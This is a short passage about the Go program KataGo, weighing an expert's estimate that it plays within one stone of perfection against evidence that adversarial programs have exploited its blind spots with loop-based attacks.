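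Morse believes that KataGo is within one stone of perfection, meaning that a perfect player who did not know which positions KataGo misjudges would gain at most about 14 points per game against it. He bases this estimate partly on how close the games between top programs are. That is weak evidence about blind spots, because programs that misjudge the same positions won't exploit each other's mistakes there. A player who knew about the blind spots could gain far more than 14 points, as the adversary's wins over the 2022 network show.

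Morse finds such attacks boring because they exploit only the current KataGo and the developers can train the next version to resist them. He also thinks there are many other weaknesses that are harder for people to understand than the loops. He says the sponsors of Shin's match hope to hold one every year and may gradually remove the restrictions on KataGo. Those games should show more clearly how far ahead KataGo is in ordinary play, but they will reveal little about its blind spots unless a player looks for one.
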